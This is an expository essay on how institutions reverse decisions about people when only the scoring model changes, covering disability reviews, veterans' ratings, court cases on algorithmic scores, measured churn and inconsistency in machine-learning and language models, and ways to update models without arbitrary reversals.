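Some changes are too small to justify reversing a decision. The Social Security Administration's *Comparison of Symptoms, Signs, and Laboratory Findings When Evaluating Medical Improvement (MI)* (2023) tells examiners to ignore any change within a test's standard error, the amount by which its results typically vary because of measurement error. They should also ignore minor changes that obviously make no difference, such as a rise in a disabled child's IQ score from 63 to 67 when the relevant disability listing has a limit of 70 and nothing else has changed. A scoring system that reversed decisions whenever a score crossed a threshold could do so because of measurement error alone.

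The exceptions in question 5 closely resemble a list of legitimate reasons that Arnold gave in June 1984. Some cover people who haven't improved medically but can now work, such as someone limited to sedentary work who has retrained as a computer programmer. Others cover people whose condition was never as disabling as the agency thought. In all these cases the examiner must still show that the person can work now. Benefits can end without showing this if the person obtained them by fraud, won't cooperate with the review, can't be found, or refuses prescribed treatment without good reason.

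The exception for mistakes is narrow. It applies if the agency approved someone for having epileptic seizures more than once a month, but the records show only one or two a year. It doesn't apply if an earlier examiner judged a person's diabetes to be as severe as a listed condition, the medical findings are the same today, and the new examiner thinks that judgment was clearly wrong. The agency calls reversing a decision on that basis *substitution of judgment* and forbids it. Replacing an old score with a new model's different score for the same facts, without identifying a specific error, is much like substitution of judgment.

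An institution that wants to replace an old model with a more accurate one might instead rely on the exception for better diagnostic techniques. If a new heart test shows that a condition is less disabling than an older test suggested, benefits can end even though the person's heart hasn't changed. But the technique must have become generally available after the last favourable decision, and the agency must have announced it publicly. The examiner also needs substantial evidence from the technique about that person.

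Proof of change depends on keeping records. If the agency loses the old file and can't reconstruct the relevant parts, it can't find medical improvement. Unless an exception applies, a person who can work may keep receiving benefits because of the agency's poor filing. This is expensive, but the alternative would penalize the claimant for a loss of records that only the agency could have prevented. The standard remains in force. The Social Security Administration's *Adjudicator and Medical or Psychological Consultant (MC/PC) Roles in Considering Medical Improvement* (2026), revised in October, normally requires examiners to document their comparison of the old and new findings.

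### Uneven application

The written standard did not make examiners consistent. In 2006 GAO asked the directors of the state offices that carry out the reviews how much a person's capacity for work had to increase. Seventeen said a large or very large amount, 24 said a moderate amount, and 8 said a minor increase or any increase was enough. The same person could therefore keep or lose benefits depending on where they lived.

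GAO also described a case in which an examiner ended benefits for a person with a back injury because the back now moved more freely. Six months later, on appeal, another examiner looked at the same medical evidence, gave more weight to the person's continuing pain, and restored the benefits. GAO had no basis for saying which examiner was right. Requiring proof of change narrows the question an examiner has to answer, but examiners can still disagree about whether something has changed.

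Many offices had also come to presume that people were still disabled. Of the 48 directors who answered this question, 31 said that their offices did so. Examiners are supposed to start out neutral, without inferring anything about a person's present condition from the earlier approval. The confusion is understandable, since a neutral examiner who finds no improvement must usually continue the benefits, just as one who presumed disability would. But when the evidence is mixed, a presumption can lead an examiner to demand stronger proof of improvement than the law requires.

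About 5 percent of full reviews between 1999 and 2005 ended in a loss of benefits, for medical improvement or other reasons such as failure to cooperate. Some officials thought the standard kept this figure artificially low, but GAO found no data that could show whether they were right. The 45 percent rate of the early 1980s is a poor comparison because the agency had started with the people it thought least likely to qualify.

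One large group still gets a fresh review. When children who receive Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with low incomes, turn 18, examiners largely apply the rules for new applicants. This is easier to defend than the reviews of 1981 because childhood benefits depend on how a condition limits a child, and the agency has never decided whether the person can work, which is the test for adult benefits.

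### Veterans and visa holders

American veterans get stronger protection than Social Security claimants, and it grows with time. The Department of Veterans Affairs rates each disability as a percentage, which determines the monthly payment. Once a rating has lasted five years, the department can't reduce it based on an examination less thorough than the one that supported it. Once a rating has stayed at or above a given level for twenty years, the department can't reduce it below that level, even if the veteran has fully recovered, unless it shows that the rating was based on fraud.

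To provide this certainty, the rule gives up path independence almost completely, since a veteran who recovered long ago may receive more than a new applicant with a worse condition. The law also protects newer ratings when the department revises its rating schedule, the table that turns medical findings into percentages. A revision can't lower a veteran's existing rating unless the disability has improved. Replacing one scoring model with another raises the same problem, which this second rule solves by applying the new table only to new decisions and to people whose condition has improved.

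The US immigration service has twice reversed its policy on deferring to its own earlier approvals. In 2004 it told officers to defer to them when an employer asked to extend a foreign worker's temporary status and the parties and facts were the same. Officers could depart from an approval because of a material error, a material change or significant new information. The service withdrew these instructions in 2017, arguing that the applicant always bears the burden of proof and that officers should not have to retrieve old files. It restored deference in 2021, and a regulation that took effect in January 2025 made it binding.

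A worker whose job never changed could therefore face a different rule at each renewal. The 2017 argument about the burden of proof is weaker than it looks, because Arnold had shown that an institution can be required to give a reason for reopening a case while the applicant must still prove eligibility overall. The argument about files is more practical, but an institution can answer it by keeping better records.

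### The teacher whose score fell from 14 to 1

Most people scored repeatedly by an algorithm have no such rules to protect them. Sheri Lederman, who taught nine- and ten-year-olds in Great Neck, New York, had to go to court. The state used a statistical model to give each teacher a *growth score* out of 20. The model predicted each pupil's test results from those of similar pupils, and teachers scored well if their pupils beat the predictions. Lederman scored 14 ("Effective") in 2012–13 and 1 ("Ineffective") in 2013–14. The following year she was rated "Effective" again, with a score much closer to 14 than to 1.

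Her pupils' results had changed much less. In the first year, 68.75 percent met the state standard in both English and mathematics. In the second year, 61.1 percent met it in English and 72.2 percent in mathematics, about twice the state average of 31 percent. These figures fit a class of 16 followed by a class of 18, which would mean that 11 pupils met the English standard each year. In classes that small, a few children having a bad day can noticeably change the average.

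The state replied that Lederman was confusing growth with attainment. A pupil who starts the year far above the standard can learn very little and still meet it, so steady pass rates don't prove steady progress. According to an economist at the company that built the model, 26 of Lederman's 32 results were worse than those of similar pupils elsewhere. (The judgment calls them 32 students, but the pass rates suggest that this number combines both subjects.) The economist also found that of the 100 teachers whose pupils had the most similar earlier scores, 80 were rated effective and five highly effective, so teachers with strong pupils could still be rated well.

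This is a good answer to the argument from pass rates, but it doesn't explain why a teacher's effectiveness would collapse and recover within two years. Lederman's experts offered other explanations, including that the test left strong pupils little room to improve. One child, whose third-grade mathematics score was in the top percentile, got 64 questions right and two wrong the next year. That result fell short of the model's prediction and earned Lederman only 27 points out of 100 for growth. An economist who had advised the state's education board said such models need several years of results to be reliable. A school principal reported that about a third of teachers had moved by a whole category between years.

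The rating also depended on how other teachers scored. The state had decided in advance to rate 7 percent of teachers ineffective every year, 9 percent developing, 77 percent effective and 7 percent highly effective. If every teacher in New York had improved equally, 7 percent would still have received the lowest rating. Lederman could not appeal because the state had no procedure for challenging a growth score.

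The trial judge, McDonough, ruled in *In the Matter of the Application of Sheri G. Lederman* (2016) that her score and rating were "arbitrary and capricious", which in New York law means that an official acted without a sound basis in reason or regard for the facts. He gave five grounds: evidence that the model was biased against teachers with very strong or very weak pupils, the effect of her small class with many strong pupils, the fact that such pupils could not show as much growth as others, the unexplained fall in her score from 14 to 1, and the fixed percentages, which he found the most telling. He accepted that growth and attainment differ, but said the state had not explained the fall or how her results could have earned almost the lowest possible score.

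The ruling is narrower than its reputation as a defeat for algorithms might suggest. McDonough cancelled one teacher's score and rating for one year. He declined to decide whether the model as a whole was unlawful, because the state had since created an appeal procedure, barred the scores from affecting anyone's employment until after 2018–19, and promised a new model. He also did not hold that every large swing needs an explanation, since the unexplained swing was only one of his five grounds. The burden of proof stayed on Lederman throughout. She met it with affidavits from seven experts, which few people could obtain to contest a single score.

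### When an algorithm replaced the nurses

In Arkansas, decisions about thousands of people's home care changed because the state changed its method. The state pays for aides to help elderly and disabled people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person received. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm instead, which sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and assigned each group a number of hours.

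Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had advanced dementia, could not leave her bed and used a feeding tube. Her care fell from 46 hours a week to 35. She was among the 47 percent of participants who lost hours, according to *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, an account by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers represented her. At the trial, the algorithm's inventor found that the department's software was faulty and had put her in a less severe group than it should have.

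The federal judge ruled that the department had not given Jacobs adequate notice of the changes in how it set her hours. The department had to restore her hours unless it explained in writing the specific reasons for cutting them. The order covered only Jacobs, though the department promised to fix its notices for everyone.

Seven other participants sued in a state court in January 2017 over how the department had adopted the algorithm. The Arkansas Department of Human Services reports that the judge ruled against it in May 2018 because its public notice of the new rule had not described the nature and significance of the change. This much broader order stopped the department from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it had properly adopted the rule. The department appealed.

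The federal judge faulted the department for what it failed to tell Jacobs, and the state judge for what it failed to tell the public before changing its method. Neither order required the department to show that a person needed less care than before. It could have made many of the same cuts if it had sent each participant a proper letter and properly adopted the rule.

Requiring proof of change would have protected Jacobs much better, because the department could hardly have shown that her needs had fallen by 11 hours a week. But there is a case for letting the department change its method. Two nurses might give the same person different hours, and a uniform rule can't remove such differences without changing some people's care. The state could have used the algorithm only for new participants and protected existing ones, as the veterans' law does, but new participants would then have received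 less than others with the same needs.

A later lawsuit involved three people who appealed against cuts that followed a computerised assessment and asked to keep their care in the meantime. The department cut it anyway, leaving them without help for months. The state settled in 2023 for $460,000 (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*). It agreed that anyone who appeals in time will automatically keep their existing care until the appeal ends, unless they choose otherwise. This protects people from the worst effects of a mistaken reversal without prejudging the appeal.

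### Choosing a rule for automated decisions

| | Fresh review | Presumption of continuity | Proof of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the institution must show | No reason to depart from its earlier decision | Some credible evidence of change or error | An actual change or a listed exception, and that the person no longer qualifies |
| If the evidence is the same but the opinion differs | It may reverse | It may not reverse | It may not reverse |
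| Main danger | Correct approvals get overturned | Weak evidence may be enough to reopen a case | Mistaken approvals last |

Requiring proof of change makes sense for support that people live on, such as Amina's, provided the agency keeps the necessary records. It makes less sense for decisions that put others at risk, because a prison that rated an inmate's risk too low should not have to wait for the inmate to become more dangerous before correcting the rating. Fresh review is also reasonable when the institution faces a new question, such as when a disabled child becomes an adult.

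A scoring system can carry out part of the comparison automatically. Suppose Amina's agency approved her in March with one version of its model and refused her in September with another. It can put her March facts and her September facts through both versions:

- If the old version approves both sets of facts and the new version refuses both, the model made the difference.
- If each version approves the March facts and refuses the September facts, the change in her facts made the difference.
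- If only one version treats the two sets of facts differently, both the facts and the choice of version affected the outcome, and someone has to examine the case.

The second result still doesn't prove change in the Social Security sense, because it may reflect something irrelevant, such as a new address. An official must check that the change affects whether Amina qualifies. The agency can't run the comparison unless it has kept her March data and a working copy of the old model. If it has discarded either, the rule for lost files suggests that it should keep paying her unless it can establish a relevant change, or a recognised exception, by other means.

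## How often does the answer change when the person has not?

Amina's agency can run her facts through both versions of its model to see whether the change of version caused the different answer. That check would rarely matter if versions almost always agreed about people whose facts had stayed the same. Researchers have measured how often versions disagree, using simulated people, heart attack patients, molecules and chatbot answers. The rates range from zero to well over half of cases, depending on the kind of system and how close the cases were.

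### Equally accurate models

Suppose the agency trains its model twice and gets two versions with the same accuracy. They can still give different answers about Amina. The training records may differ, because an agency that retrains every year drops some old cases and adds new ones. Training also involves chance. The software usually starts a neural network with random internal numbers, then feeds it the records in random order and adjusts the numbers slightly after each small batch. A number called the *seed* determines all these random choices, so a new seed can produce a different model from the same records. Engineers may also change the training settings, such as the size of each adjustment.

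A large network has so many internal numbers that many different combinations fit the past cases about equally well. Researchers call it *predictive multiplicity* when models of similar accuracy give conflicting predictions about the same people.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how often models gave different answers about the same, unchanged molecules. For each of nine collections of molecules, they trained ten neural networks to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. Each network learned from a different random sample of the same training records. Depending on the collection, two networks differed in accuracy by an average of only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but gave opposite answers for 8.0 to 21.8 percent of the molecules.

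As in the earlier example of Amina's agency changing models, gains and losses largely cancel out. In one collection, a typical pair of networks differed by 1.8 percentage points in accuracy but disagreed on 16.1 percent of the molecules. The better network was right on roughly 9 percent of the molecules where the other was wrong, and wrong on roughly 7 percent where the other was right. Each network was wrong on about 22 percent of the molecules, so the two would have disagreed on about 44 percent if they had never made the same mistake.

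More training data reduced churn only a little. In the same collection, churn was 18.2 percent with 200 training molecules, 14.9 percent with 800 and 16.1 percent with all 968. In the three most lopsided collections, churn was two to four times higher among molecules of the rarer kind than among the more common kind. This pattern would be worrying in credit or criminal justice, where systems often try to predict the rarer outcome, but results from molecules are weak evidence about borrowers or prisoners.

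### One patient, a hundred models

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) deals more directly with decisions about people. It proposes two measures of instability across many retrained versions of a model. The first is the width of the range that contains the middle 95 percent of a patient's predicted risks. The second is the flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models that put the patient on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. If 28 out of 100 models recommend treatment and 72 don't, the flip rate is about 41 percent.

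The researchers retrained each type of model 100 times and tested every version on the same 10,000 cases. Some cases were simulated people whose true risks the researchers had set. Others were real patients from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments. The researchers changed the training records in some runs and only the random seed in others.

The table shows results for simulated people with a true risk of 50 to 60 percent, near the decision threshold of about 53 percent. The models learned from 5,000 records. Logistic regression is a simple formula that adds up weighted facts and turns the total into a probability.

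| Model | Range of predictions, new records | Range, new seed only | Flip rate, new records | Flip rate, new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact fitting | 8 points | 0 | 12% | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random batches | 12 points | 11 points | 14% | 13% |
| Larger neural network | 15 points | 10 points | 17% | 11% |

All three were right about 74 percent of the time, so accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer one. The two logistic regressions use the same formula but are fitted differently. Exact fitting finds the single best set of weights, so it gives the same result every time. Fitting in random batches stops at slightly different weights on each run, and that alone flips one in eight decisions near the threshold. An agency could remove this source of reversals by switching to exact fitting, without losing accuracy.

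The results varied much more when the models had only 500 records to learn from. For people with a true risk of 40 to 50 percent, the larger neural network's predictions then covered a range of 49 points, and two versions disagreed about the decision 40 percent of the time.

In Miller and Blume's results for neural networks near the threshold, changing only the seed produced about 30 percent as much spread as drawing new training records when there were 500 records, and about 60 percent as much when there were 5,000. These figures suggest that the seed matters less than new records, although Miller and Blume describe the two effects as comparable. The variation from the seed is still large, given that the seed has nothing to do with the patient.

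They also followed one simulated person, with a true risk of 38.1 percent, through 100 training runs on 500 records. For people with true risks of 30 to 40 percent, the larger network's predictions typically spanned 47 percentage points when the records changed and 12 when only the seed changed. These people were some way below the threshold, so the decision changed less often than those ranges might suggest. Two versions disagreed on the decision 13 percent of the time with new records and 2 percent of the time with a new seed.

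### Why reversals cluster near the threshold

An unstable score changes the decision only if it crosses the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 and a person's score varies between retrainings along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, roughly what a 15-point range implies. If the person's average score is also 50, each retrained version is equally likely to approve or refuse, so two versions disagree half the time. At an average of 54 they disagree 27 percent of the time, at 58 about 4 percent, and at 62 less than 0.3 percent.

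Miller and Blume's flip rates fall just as steeply. With 5,000 records, the larger network's rate was 17 percent for people with a true risk of 50 to 60 percent, 0.1 percent for those between 60 and 70, and zero above that. An overall churn rate is therefore a poor estimate of any one person's chance of a reversal. If 2 percent of decisions change with each new version, most people may face almost no risk of a reversal while a few face a risk close to 50 percent.

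In the heart attack example, scores and decisions can be unstable for different patients. About 7 percent of these patients died within 30 days, and the treatment threshold was a predicted risk of about 7 percent. The neural networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, who were so far above the threshold that the decision often stayed the same. A doctor who saw the predicted risk as well as the decision might still be alarmed by a large change.

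Because reversals cluster, an institution can often tell in advance whose decision could easily flip. Prastalo and Jablonka suggest training one extra model on a fresh sample of the same records and ranking cases by how much the two models disagree. The second model is needed because a single score, even one near the threshold, doesn't show how much that person's score would vary between models. Reviewing the 30 percent of cases with the most disagreement caught 48 to 83 percent of the flips across ten retrainings, compared with about 30 percent for a random selection of the same size. When all ten networks were used for the ranking, the same share of cases included 58 to 100 percent of the flips.

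Ranking by disagreement also did better in every collection than ranking by a single model's uncertainty. The advantage ranged from 1 to 13 percentage points more flips in the top tenth. Neither ranking finds cases that every version gets wrong, because those cases never flip.

### Putting the same case to a language model again

Language models can reverse a decision without retraining. For example, two OpenAI models rated the same CV "fit" in one run and "not fit" in the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how often this happens with two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared two answers to the same question and picked the better one or declared a tie. It did this 50 times for each of 29 questions on subjects such as writing, coding and ethics.

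On average, 13.3 percent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the model's most common verdict on that question. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 questions and GPT-4.1-mini never changed its on 10, but each model gave a different verdict from its most common one more than 20 percent of the time on 8 others. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini gave its most common verdict in only 44 percent of runs.

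Yagubyan's measure, the share of verdicts that differ from the model's usual one, is lower than retest disagreement, which is how often two runs differ from each other. If a model gives the same verdict in 80 percent of runs, Yagubyan's measure is 20 percent, but two runs will differ 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

Yagubyan also made the test deliberately hard by choosing pairs of answers that were almost equally good, which is equivalent to testing only people near a threshold. The order of the two answers changed between runs, so part of the variation may come from the order rather than from chance.

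The same models also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. About 45 percent of the variation in these scores came from repeating the same request, and the rest from differences between the answers. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. A lender that used such a model to rate applicants and accepted everyone who scored 8 or more would accept or reject many applicants by chance.

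Companies can reduce the randomness through a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable next piece of text instead of drawing one at random. Setting it to zero cut the share of unusual verdicts to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, whose verdicts still split evenly on one question.

Some variation remains even without random sampling because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a busy server may change the order depending on which other requests it is handling. If two words are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks and all the text that follows. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of traffic in *Same Patient, Different Order* by running two small models on their own computer. With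 one request at a time and no random sampling, 20 identical requests always produced identical text. When they sent other requests at the same time, 4 out of 12 tests produced more than one version. A claimant's result could therefore depend slightly on how many other people were using the system.

### Newer models

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, most of them newer than Yagubyan's judges, on exercises such as writing an example of a concept and then judging whether the example fits. They repeated 200 of these exercises five times each, with identical prompts and settings. On average, 92.3 percent of the runs matched the most common result. The figure was 96.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 95.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 94.7 percent for GPT-5.2, 90.0 percent for GPT-5 and 82.5 percent for Mistral Large.

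Most of these figures are better than the result for Yagubyan's judges, which matched their usual verdict about 86 percent of the time. But the exercises were not chosen to be close calls, and each of the five figures comes from only 14 to 25 exercises, so the figures suggest but do not establish that newer models are more consistent.

A test on profiles of real people also found high consistency in two models, but not in a third. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 Americans who had answered a national survey. The models predicted each person's answers to two questions about vaccines, and did so ten times at a low temperature. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs and 0 means no more than chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6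 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other, so a recent model can still be quite inconsistent. All three models have newer successors, which may score differently.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also consistently wrong. It predicted that 34 percent of these people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4 percent did. Its average error was 2.7 times as large for Republicans as for Democrats. Repeating the question would have produced nearly the same mistakes about the same people. Mancoridis and Hitzig similarly found that models that applied concepts more consistently when writing and then judging their own output also tended to reproduce more of a set of known medical mistakes.

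### Saying the same thing in different words

Real reassessments rarely repeat a case word for word. The company may reword its instructions to the model, which changes the function h in the earlier notation. The person may describe the same facts in different words, which changes x but should not change the judgment.

Yagubyan tested the first kind of change by writing a second set of instructions with the same meaning as the original. Each model judged ten questions under both versions, 20 times each. The most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 comparisons. Taking a majority vote over many runs would not have prevented these changes, because the majority verdict itself changed.

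Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, also suggests that wording matters more than chance. Eight models at zero temperature chose between competing values, such as security and tradition. When Lee gave them the same scenarios again, they made the same choice 91.7 to 98.6 percent of the time. Across five versions of a dilemma, all five choices matched only 57.4 to 69.2 percent of the time. However, five choices are less likely to match than two, and the models wrote the dilemmas themselves, so the versions may have differed in substance. The retest figures are also doubtful, because Lee reports a gap of three to four weeks before the retest but first used two of the models in the same month the paper appeared.

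Job interviews are an example of the second kind of change, because a candidate who applies again is unlikely to repeat an answer word for word. Alsayed (2026) used artificial interview answers in *When AI Should Not Decide*, each written in a standard, a conversational and a concise version. A language model assessed them, and the system then recommended advancing the candidate, rejecting them or deferring the decision. In 27 sets from an early round, the three versions appeared to have the same meaning and deserve the same result. All three got the same recommendation in 23 of these sets when the model gave each answer numerical scores, and in 25 when it sorted the evidence into positive, negative and insufficient.

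In one of the inconsistent sets, the candidate explained how to investigate duplicate customer orders. The system advanced one version of the answer and rejected the other two. An AI model wrote the answers, and AI-assisted checks were used to determine which ones were equivalent, so some versions may have differed in substance. For example, a concise answer can leave out a detail that an employer would want to hear.

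### When the system also acts

Some systems take actions as well as give verdicts, and the actions can vary while the verdict stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues studied clinical agents, which are language models that look up patient records and then order tests, medication or referrals. They gave two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system and ran each task five times with identical inputs.

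At a temperature of 0.7, Llama placed an order in at least one run on 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. On 28, it changed the content, for example by recording a different value or dose. At a temperature close to zero, its orders differed on 11 of the 21 tasks where it placed any. Qwen was steadier. Its orders differed on 10 of 20 tasks at the higher temperature and 3 of 20 at the lower one, and it never changed the clinical content.

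The simulation's grading often missed this. On 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, it recorded the same failure every time even though the agent had done something different. A benefits agency that compared only approvals and refusals could miss the same problem. Its agent might refuse Amina twice but request a medical report the first time and bank statements the second, so she wouldn't know what to provide.

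These rates are weak evidence about stronger agents. Both models were small, and the researchers had compressed them to run on an ordinary graphics card. Some orders differed only because the agent had sent them to the wrong address in the record system. No agent that completed a task in all five runs changed what it ordered. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that a leading model might show none of these problems.

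### Twenty-four reviews

Even a small risk of error adds up over frequent reviews, such as the weekly reassessments described earlier. The rate at which runs disagree sets a lower limit on that risk. When two runs give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, one of them is wrong, so a system whose runs disagree on 6 percent of cases must be wrong at least 3 percent of the time on average.

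Suppose Amina's agency reviews everyone monthly, and each review has a 3 percent chance of refusing a claimant who qualifies. If the errors are independent, her chance of at least one wrongful refusal in two years is 52 percent (1 − 0.97^24). The agency could still truthfully report that 97 percent of its decisions about qualified claimants were correct.

Independence is a strong assumption. It would roughly fit a language model that drew a fresh random answer each month and had the same chance of error for everyone. A fixed formula without randomness, by contrast, gives the same answer every month as long as the facts don't change. Its errors are perfectly correlated, so only 3 percent of qualified claimants are ever refused, but they are refused all 24 times. If the agency retrained such a formula once a year, and the two versions made independent errors, the chance of at least one wrongful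 refusal would be about 6 percent (1 − 0.97^2). The risk depends on the number of independent chances for error, which may be far smaller than the number of reviews.

Real systems are likely to fall somewhere in between, because answers change mostly for people near the threshold. Suppose a tenth of qualified claimants each face a 30 percent chance of wrongful refusal every month and the rest face none. The average monthly rate across all qualified claimants is still 3 percent. But over two years, almost everyone in that tenth will be refused at least once, and they will be refused about seven times on average.

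The harm also depends on what happens after a refusal. The table compares the three patterns for 1,000 people who qualify throughout. In one column, a refused person loses one month's support and gets a new decision at the next review. In the other, the first refusal ends support for the rest of the two years.

| Pattern of errors | People wrongly refused at least once | Average months lost per person, if the next review can restore support | Average months lost, if the first refusal is final |
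|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 3% for everyone | 519 | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| 30% for a tenth, none for the rest | 100 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Always the same 3% | 30 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the next review can correct a wrong refusal, the total loss is the same under each pattern of errors, and only its distribution differs. Independent errors then look fairer, since many people lose a month or two of support and nobody is likely to lose the whole two years. But if a refusal is final, independent errors cause ten times as much loss as perfectly correlated ones, because every review is another chance to lose the support permanently.

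This limits the case for using randomness to avoid rejecting the same person everywhere. A fresh draw gives a rejected applicant another chance to get in, but it also puts people who already have a benefit, parole or a home at risk of losing it. Many decisions that are reversible on paper are closer to the last column in practice. Amina could lose her flat after one month without support, even if the agency approved her again the next. Joan Kuzmin, whose condition had barely changed, went 21 months without her disability status before regaining it.

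## How can a model be updated without arbitrary reversals?

If Amina's agency never updated its model, no update could reverse a decision, but the agency would keep making the same mistakes about the same people, and the model would probably become less accurate as illnesses, treatments and jobs changed. If the agency does update, it can limit the number of decisions that change for no good reason through the way it trains the new model, the way it turns scores into decisions, or a promise to people that certain changes won't happen to them.

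### Training the new model to agree with the old one

When a yes-or-no question has a right answer, every decision that differs between two versions is either a fix, where the old version was wrong, or a break, where it was right. So:

churn = fixes + breaks

gain in accuracy = fixes − breaks

In the earlier example, the agency's new model made 55 fixes and 45 breaks among 1,000 claimants, changing 100 decisions for a net gain of 10 correct ones. Ten fixes and no breaks would have produced the same gain, so the other 90 changes did not improve overall accuracy. Milani Fard, Cormier and colleagues called this unnecessary churn in *Launch and Iterate* (2016), and reduced it by training the new model to stay closer to the old model's predictions.

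Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, penalised breaks in particular. They were concerned about experts, such as doctors, who learn when they can trust a tool. An update that makes the tool more accurate overall can still make these experts' decisions worse if it adds errors in cases where they have learned to trust it. Training normally minimises the *loss*, a number that grows as the model's errors on past cases get worse. The researchers added a second term:

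total loss = loss on all cases + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

If λ is 0, this is ordinary training. If λ is 2, an error on a case the old model got right counts three times as much as an error on one it got wrong. The new model's *backward compatibility* is the share of the old model's correct decisions that it preserves.

Suppose the agency's old model was right about 800 of the 1,000 claimants. The new model fixes 55 wrong decisions and breaks 45 correct ones, so its compatibility is 94 percent. With a larger λ, the agency might instead get a model that makes 15 fixes and 8 breaks. Compatibility rises to 99 percent and churn falls from 100 decisions to 23, but the gain in accuracy falls from 10 claimants to 7. Compared with the first new model, 37 fewer people lose a correct decision, but 40 more are left with a wrong one that could have been fixed.

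The method depends on knowing which old decisions were right, but a decision can turn out right partly by luck. If a prison rates an inmate as low risk and the inmate has a 30 percent chance of reoffending, the rating will look correct 70 percent of the time. The method also protects some groups more than others. If the old model was right about 90 percent of men and 70 percent of women, the extra penalty covers a larger share of men than of women.

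An agency that rents a language model from a company usually can't change how that company trains it. The agency can stay on a fixed, dated version until the company retires it, or train a small add-on for the new version. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) tested the second approach on an update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2, both of which are now old. The add-on reduced breaks by up to 40 percent, so most of them remained even in the best case.

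### Averaging several models

Averaging several models' scores reduces the part of a score that depends on chance in training. If one person's score has a standard deviation of σ across training runs, the average score from k independently trained models has a standard deviation of σ/√k.

In the earlier example with a threshold of 50, a person whose scores averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 4 got opposite decisions from two versions 27 percent of the time. If each version were the average of nine models, the standard deviation would fall to 1.3 and the disagreement rate to about 0.3 percent. Someone whose scores averaged exactly 50 would gain nothing, because two versions would still disagree half the time.

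The nine models also have to vary independently. If they all learn from the same records, any quirk in those records affects all of them. If half of the variance comes from these shared quirks, the standard deviation falls only to about 3, and the two versions disagree 16 percent of the time. Training each model on a different sample of the records helps more than changing only the random seed.

An agency that uses a language model can run it several times on each case and take a majority vote. For the earlier model that gave its usual verdict 80 percent of the time, two five-run votes on the same case would differ 11 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for two single runs. Voting this way takes five times as much computing and doesn't help if a new version has a different usual verdict.

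### Sending close cases to a person

The people whom averaging doesn't help have scores close to the threshold, so an institution can have staff review their cases. Suppose a lender gives preferred status to customers who score at least 600, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 15. If staff review every score between 580 and 620, a customer whose true score is 610 will need a review 72 percent of the time, and one whose true score is 650 will need one about 2 percent of the time. A wider range includes more doubtful cases but increases salary costs and delays.

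Staff may also be less consistent than the software. US federal prisons score inmates with a risk tool called PATTERN. Staff originally did this by hand, which only involved filling in a form and adding up points. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* compared their results with those of a program that applied the same scoring rules to prison records. The risk category differed for more than 20 percent of inmates. Mismatches were most common on complicated items, such as misconduct reports, but also occurred on simple ones, such as whether someone had a conviction for a sex offence. The prisons had fully automated the scoring by August 2021.

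Human review is therefore most useful when the reviewer has information that the model lacks, such as a letter from Amina's doctor. A reviewer who only repeats the model's work may add new errors.

### Buffer zones

Instead of reviewing close cases, the lender could make the status harder to lose than to gain. Consider the customer who deserves the status because their true score is 610. With a single threshold of 600, each review has a 25 percent chance of wrongly removing it, since a random error only has to lower the score by more than 10 points. If the lender removes the status only below 580, that chance falls to 2.3 percent. Over ten reviews with independent errors, the customer's chance of losing the status at least once falls from about 95 percent to 21 percent.

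The table shows the cost. Newcomers need a score of 600, while existing holders keep the status unless they score below 580.

| True score | Chance that a newcomer gets in | Chance that a holder keeps the status |
|---|---|---|
| 570 | 2% | 25% |
| 585 | 16% | 63% |
| 600 | 50% | 91% |
| 610 | 75% | 98% |

Two people with a true score of 585 both fall short of qualifying, but at each review the lender has a 16 percent chance of admitting the one who is a new applicant and a 63 percent chance of letting the one who is a current holder keep the status. The holder's advantage shrinks with repeated reviews, since only about 10 percent of holders at 585 will keep the status through five in a row. But a holder at 595 has a 42 percent chance of keeping it through all five.

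The lender could avoid favouring unqualified holders by setting the thresholds at 620 to get in and 600 to stay. The gap would be just as wide, but a qualified newcomer at 610 would get in only 25 percent of the time. A holder at 610 would also lose the 20-point margin and again have a 25 percent chance of losing the status at each review. Because its scores are imprecise, the lender has to choose who is harmed by the errors.

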